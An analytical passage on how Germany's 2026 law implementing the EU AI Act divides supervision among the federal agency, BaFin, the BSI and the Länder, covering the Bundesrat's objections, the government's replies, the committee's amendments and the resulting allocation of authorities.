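In its resolution, the committee asked for better advice, but only "within available budget funds". It also added two evaluations of the supervisory structure to the bill. The government must complete the first by the end of January 2028, less than two months after the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas begin. The second is due by late July 2029 and is the only one in which the government must expressly consider whether the authorities think they have enough money, technology and staff.

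## How the 2026 law divides supervision among the agency, BaFin, the BSI and the Länder

The federal cabinet approved the bill on 11 February 2026, and the law took effect on 29 July. In between, the Länder governments, industry associations and opposition parties asked for changes to the division of work. Parliament adopted few of them, so the law largely keeps the cabinet's division.

### The Länder governments' objections

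In its opinion of 27 March, the Bundesrat (2026) asked for the agency to supervise AI in medical devices, toys and other regulated products as well. The bill left this to the authorities that already check the products, many of them Länder authorities. The Bundesrat thought the principle of "one authority, one product" was wrong here because it would create duplicate structures at federal and Länder level. It wanted the Federation to use the exception in Article 74(3) of the AI Act to keep the Länder's costs down.

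The Länder governments also objected to having to supervise AI in their own public bodies, a task the federal government had given them after constitutional objections to the September draft. The Bundesrat now feared that many Länder authorities would interpret the AI Act differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for scarce specialists. It also warned that disagreements over police software could cause delays and endanger public safety. It proposed letting any Land transfer this supervision to the agency through a treaty with the Federation.

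On other points, the Bundesrat wanted more power for the Länder. It asked for them to have an express right to run their own sandboxes, and for the federal ordinance on the agency's sandbox to require the Bundesrat's consent. The Länder thus wanted a larger role in promoting AI and a smaller one in supervision, which is more expensive.

The Bundesrat also disputed the government's estimate of one-off costs of 28,000 euros for all the Länder and municipalities together, less than 2,000 euros per Land. It said the figure did not reflect reality and asked the Federation to pay. The Bundesregierung (2026) replied that it had surveyed Länder accounting for 76.5 percent of the Länder's market surveillance, and that under the Basic Law each level of government pays for its own tasks. The second point is a legal answer to the demand for money, but it does not make the estimate more plausible. Several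 Länder would have to build new supervisory structures, and 2,000 euros would hardly pay for a single computer workstation.

### The government's case against more centralisation

In its reply, which the Bundestag printed on 1 April, the government defended leaving the supervision of AI in products to the existing authorities. It argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or medical device that contains it. It added that many industries had asked to keep their contacts.

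This is convincing for a device whose software interprets medical scans, because the harm from an error depends on what doctors use the device for. But the existing authorities still need people who understand AI. The Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation had pointed out in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* that even good advice from the agency would leave these authorities with extra work, since they would have to examine the systems themselves.

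The government also rejected the Bundesrat's request to have the agency enforce all the AI Act's bans. The government wanted one authority in each sector to handle the bans, the high-risk duties and the transparency duties.

Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger made the constitutional argument in the Bundestag on 20 March (*zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, 2026). He said that further centralisation might seem an obvious step to public authorities but also had to be compatible with constitutional law. He did not want a new "AI super-authority" with a huge overhead.

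In its reply, the government explained that the Basic Law generally forbids mixed administration, in which federal and Länder authorities share decisions that belong to one of them. It concluded that the agency could advise a Land authority but not decide for it. It also had serious constitutional doubts about a federal authority supervising the Länder's public bodies, even for a transitional year.

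The constitutional argument is strong for police forces and schools run by the Länder but weaker for products, where the government relied on practical reasons instead in its reply to the Bundesrat. The government promised to examine the proposal for a treaty, but the final law has no clause allowing one.

### BaFin's share

The Bundesrat also wanted BaFin to supervise more of the AI that banks and insurers use. The bill limited BaFin to systems directly connected with a regulated financial activity and left a bank's other AI, such as hiring software, to the agency. The Bundesrat thought this split would mean banks constantly had to ask which authority was in charge. It noted that the AI Act's recitals cite the financial rules on risk management and corporate governance as a reason to choose financial supervisors.

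The government replied that Article 74(6) requires a direct connection. It did not want BaFin to build expertise in areas such as recruitment, and it expected authorities to settle borderline cases quickly. Hiring software is easy to classify, but a system that helps a bank manage its overall risks is harder, because it affects lending without assessing any particular customer.

No one from BaFin testified at the Bundestag's March hearing, but one witness, Robert Kilian, supported its role on behalf of the KI Bundesverband in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). He noted that BaFin already had experience checking AI components in banks' credit risk models, so it would have to adapt its existing methods rather than develop entirely new ones.

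### What the BSI and business associations wanted

The BSI was satisfied with a supporting role. In its *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), it described its cooperation with the agency as the core of the bill. It welcomed the task of authorising bodies that test biometric systems, and the plan to write requirements with the agency for checking the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. It also wanted AI supervision to fit smoothly with supervision under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements.

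Businesses mostly liked having the agency at the centre but worried about the Länder. Marvin Pawelczyk (2026), writing for the digital industry association Bitkom in *Bitkom-Stellungnahme zum Entwurf Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)*, called the overall structure complex but pragmatic. He warned of a patchwork of 16 regimes for AI in public bodies, which the planned coordination centre would not prevent because it could only advise.

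Pawelczyk also wanted a lead authority for companies active in several sectors. Every market surveillance authority would have the same full powers, so such a company could receive overlapping requests for data and conflicting orders. He asked for a formal procedure to settle responsibilities before any authority acts.

Kilian was worried about companies that sell software to schools, municipalities and police forces throughout Germany. Even if only one authority formally supervises such a company, the Länder authorities could impose different requirements on the public bodies that use its software, and the company would in practice have to satisfy all of them. This would be hardest for small companies.

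Kilian proposed a "comply or explain" rule, which parliament did not adopt. The centre would usually develop a common interpretation, and a Land authority that departed from it would have to explain why and notify the centre. The rule seems easier to reconcile with the constitution than binding instructions, because the Land authority would still make its own decision. It would also let companies see where interpretations differ.

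### The committee's changes

The Bundestag's digital committee approved its amendments on 10 June. According to the Bundestag, they give the centre a more active role. It can now offer training and publish recommendations for inspections without a request. The amendments also create a joint committee of federal and Länder authorities to discuss real cases. The recommendations and discussions are not binding, so the amendments only partly address the associations' concerns.

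Another amendment requires the agency to list on its website which authority is responsible for what and how to contact each one. This comes close to the public overview that Pawelczyk had asked for. The committee also made the agency responsible for a non-public register, required by the AI Act, of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, and for AI used by certain brokers, such as insurance brokers.

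In its accompanying resolution, the committee kept the "one-stop shop" as a goal and undertook to discuss the law's application twice a year with experts from public administration, business, civil society and research. The Greens proposed their own resolution with 21 demands, including one for the binding data protection guidelines that the federal commissioner had proposed in March. The governing parties and the AfD voted down the Greens' resolution. The Left supported it but abstained on the bill itself because it doubted the independence of a chamber made up of the agency's leaders.

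### Who supervises what

President Frank-Walter Steinmeier signed the law on 22 July. Section 2(1) of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the agency the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another body. This table applies the rules to five systems. All five process personal data, so a data protection authority also supervises how the organisation using each system handles those data.

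| AI system | Supervisor under the AI Act | Section of the law | Data protection authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private bank's credit scoring | BaFin | 2(3) | Land authority |
| A private employer's applicant screening | The agency | 2(1) | Land authority |
| AI that interprets scans in a medical device used by a private clinic | The existing authority for the device, usually a Land authority | 2(2) | Land authority |
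| Facial recognition by the Federal Police | AI surveillance chamber at the agency | 2(5) and 4 | Federal data protection commissioner |
| Facial recognition by a Land police force | The authority that the Land chooses | 2(6) | Land authority |

Each Land may choose its data protection authority to supervise its public bodies under the AI Act. The data protection authorities could therefore still get part of the role they claimed in 2025, including supervision of police AI, but only in the Länder that choose them. In those Länder, one authority would check a police system under both the AI Act and data protection law. The Federal Police will have a separate supervisor for each law, whatever the Länder decide.

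The committee made clear that each market surveillance authority also enforces the bans and transparency duties in its field. BaFin's field covers 25 groups of financial companies and institutions, and the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises. Objections and lawsuits do not suspend BaFin's orders under the law. Pawelczyk and Kilian had criticised this rule, and Kilian warned that an order could bankrupt a company whose only product was the AI system concerned.

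Under section 2(8), authorities chosen by the Länder supervise AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising. According to Kilian, the bill's explanatory notes refer here to the media authorities of the Länder, which he thought had so far shown little technical expertise in AI. The international broadcaster Deutsche Welle follows its own supervisory rules.

### The chamber and the tax authorities

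Legislators kept the ministries' design for the AI surveillance chamber, whose members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, despite the doubts about whether it complies with EU law. The chair's vote breaks a tie. The chamber supervises the high-risk systems listed in Article 74(8), unless a public body of a Land provides or uses them. It does not supervise individual uses of remote biometric identification.

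Section 9(3) requires any market surveillance authority to inform a public body's superior authority and let it comment before acting against that body. In urgent cases, the market surveillance authority can normally act without hearing these comments, but not against a law enforcement authority. The chamber must therefore hear the interior ministry before acting against the Federal Police, which the ministry oversees, even when the chamber considers a system immediately dangerous. The ministry cannot veto the measure, but waiting for its comments could delay it. Public bodies also remain exempt from fines.

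The finance ministry has much more influence over AI in the federal tax administration. If the agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it can use its enforcement powers only with the ministry's consent under section 2(7). The agency can set a reasonable deadline, and if the two do not agree by then, responsibility for the case passes to the ministry.

The finance ministry can therefore take over a case against an authority in its own area of responsibility by withholding consent. This rule is hard to reconcile with the independence that Article 70 of the AI Act requires. Action against the VBL, the pension institution for public employees, also requires consent. The committee explained this by the VBL's unusual constitutional position, since it belongs to neither the federal nor the Länder administration.

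Tax authorities must disclose data protected by tax secrecy to any market surveillance authority, including the agency, that shows it needs the data for its work. The Bundesrat had tried to remove this duty because it wanted supervisors to examine only how AI systems are built.

### How the authorities work together

The coordination centre at the agency has to help the other authorities with complex decisions when they ask. It also coordinates their cooperation and works towards uniform answers to legal questions that arise in several sectors. Wildberger had told the Bundestag that the agency would ensure uniform application of the AI Act, but under section 5 it can only encourage this.

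Public bodies can also ask the agency whether a particular system counts as high-risk. Under section 12, the responsible federal or Land ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and cover the costs. A Land that lacks experts can therefore buy this advice, but must still provide its own supervisor.

When the agency passes on a complaint, section 8 requires it to tell the complainant which authority is responsible. When another authority receives a complaint directly, it sends the agency a copy, so the agency should be able to spot problems that recur in several sectors or Länder. The law sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint, although Hessen had warned that reports of problematic AI might lead nowhere without clear deadlines and procedures. Legislators also extended Germany's whistleblower law to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

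Section 9(4) obliges market surveillance authorities to involve the data protection authorities, the Federal Cartel Office and the authority for the Cyber Resilience Act where their responsibilities are affected. They must also tell each other about planned measures. But the data protection authorities' views are not binding, and the law has no procedure for resolving disagreements. If the agency considers hiring software acceptable and a data protection authority does not, each can still act under its own law.

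The data protection authorities have a clearer role in the agency's sandbox, where they assess compliance with the AI Act's rules on reusing personal data to develop systems in the public interest. The law also allows other market surveillance and notifying authorities to run sandboxes. A data protection authority could presumably run one if its Land made it a market surveillance authority, but the law does not give the data protection authorities the general confirmation they had requested.

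Section 10 provides for cooperation on cybersecurity with the authority that Germany must name under the Cyber Resilience Act. Until Germany names one, the BSI does this work. It reports suspected security defects in high-risk systems to the responsible market surveillance authority, which decides whether to act. The BSI and the agency jointly write requirements for security checks. BaFin writes separate requirements for its field, but needs the agreement of the BSI and the agency.

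Under section 3, the BSI is also the notifying authority for biometric systems for now, while Germany's accreditation body assesses and monitors the testing organisations. The BSI would keep all these tasks if Germany designated it under the Cyber Resilience Act. The existing notifying authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products.

### Supervision since 29 July 2026

The Länder had no transition period. The Bundesrat had asked for at least twelve months so that they could choose authorities, hire staff and adjust their laws and budgets. The government refused because the agency would have had to supervise their public bodies in the meantime. The law sets no deadline for the Länder to choose an authority.

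If the Bundesrat's estimate is right, some Länder may need until the summer of 2027 to set up working supervision, a few months before the duties for high-risk systems in sensitive areas begin. But the bans and most transparency duties already apply, including to municipalities and police forces, and people can already complain about breaches.

The agency said in July that the Länder could delegate their supervision to it. The law does not specify how, and the government's constitutional doubts suggest that an administrative agreement might not be enough. A treaty seems safer but would take time to negotiate, and the agency would need more staff for the additional work.

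The chamber must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027. The report will cover 2026, when the main duties for the high-risk systems the chamber supervises did not yet apply, so it will probably contain little about enforcement.
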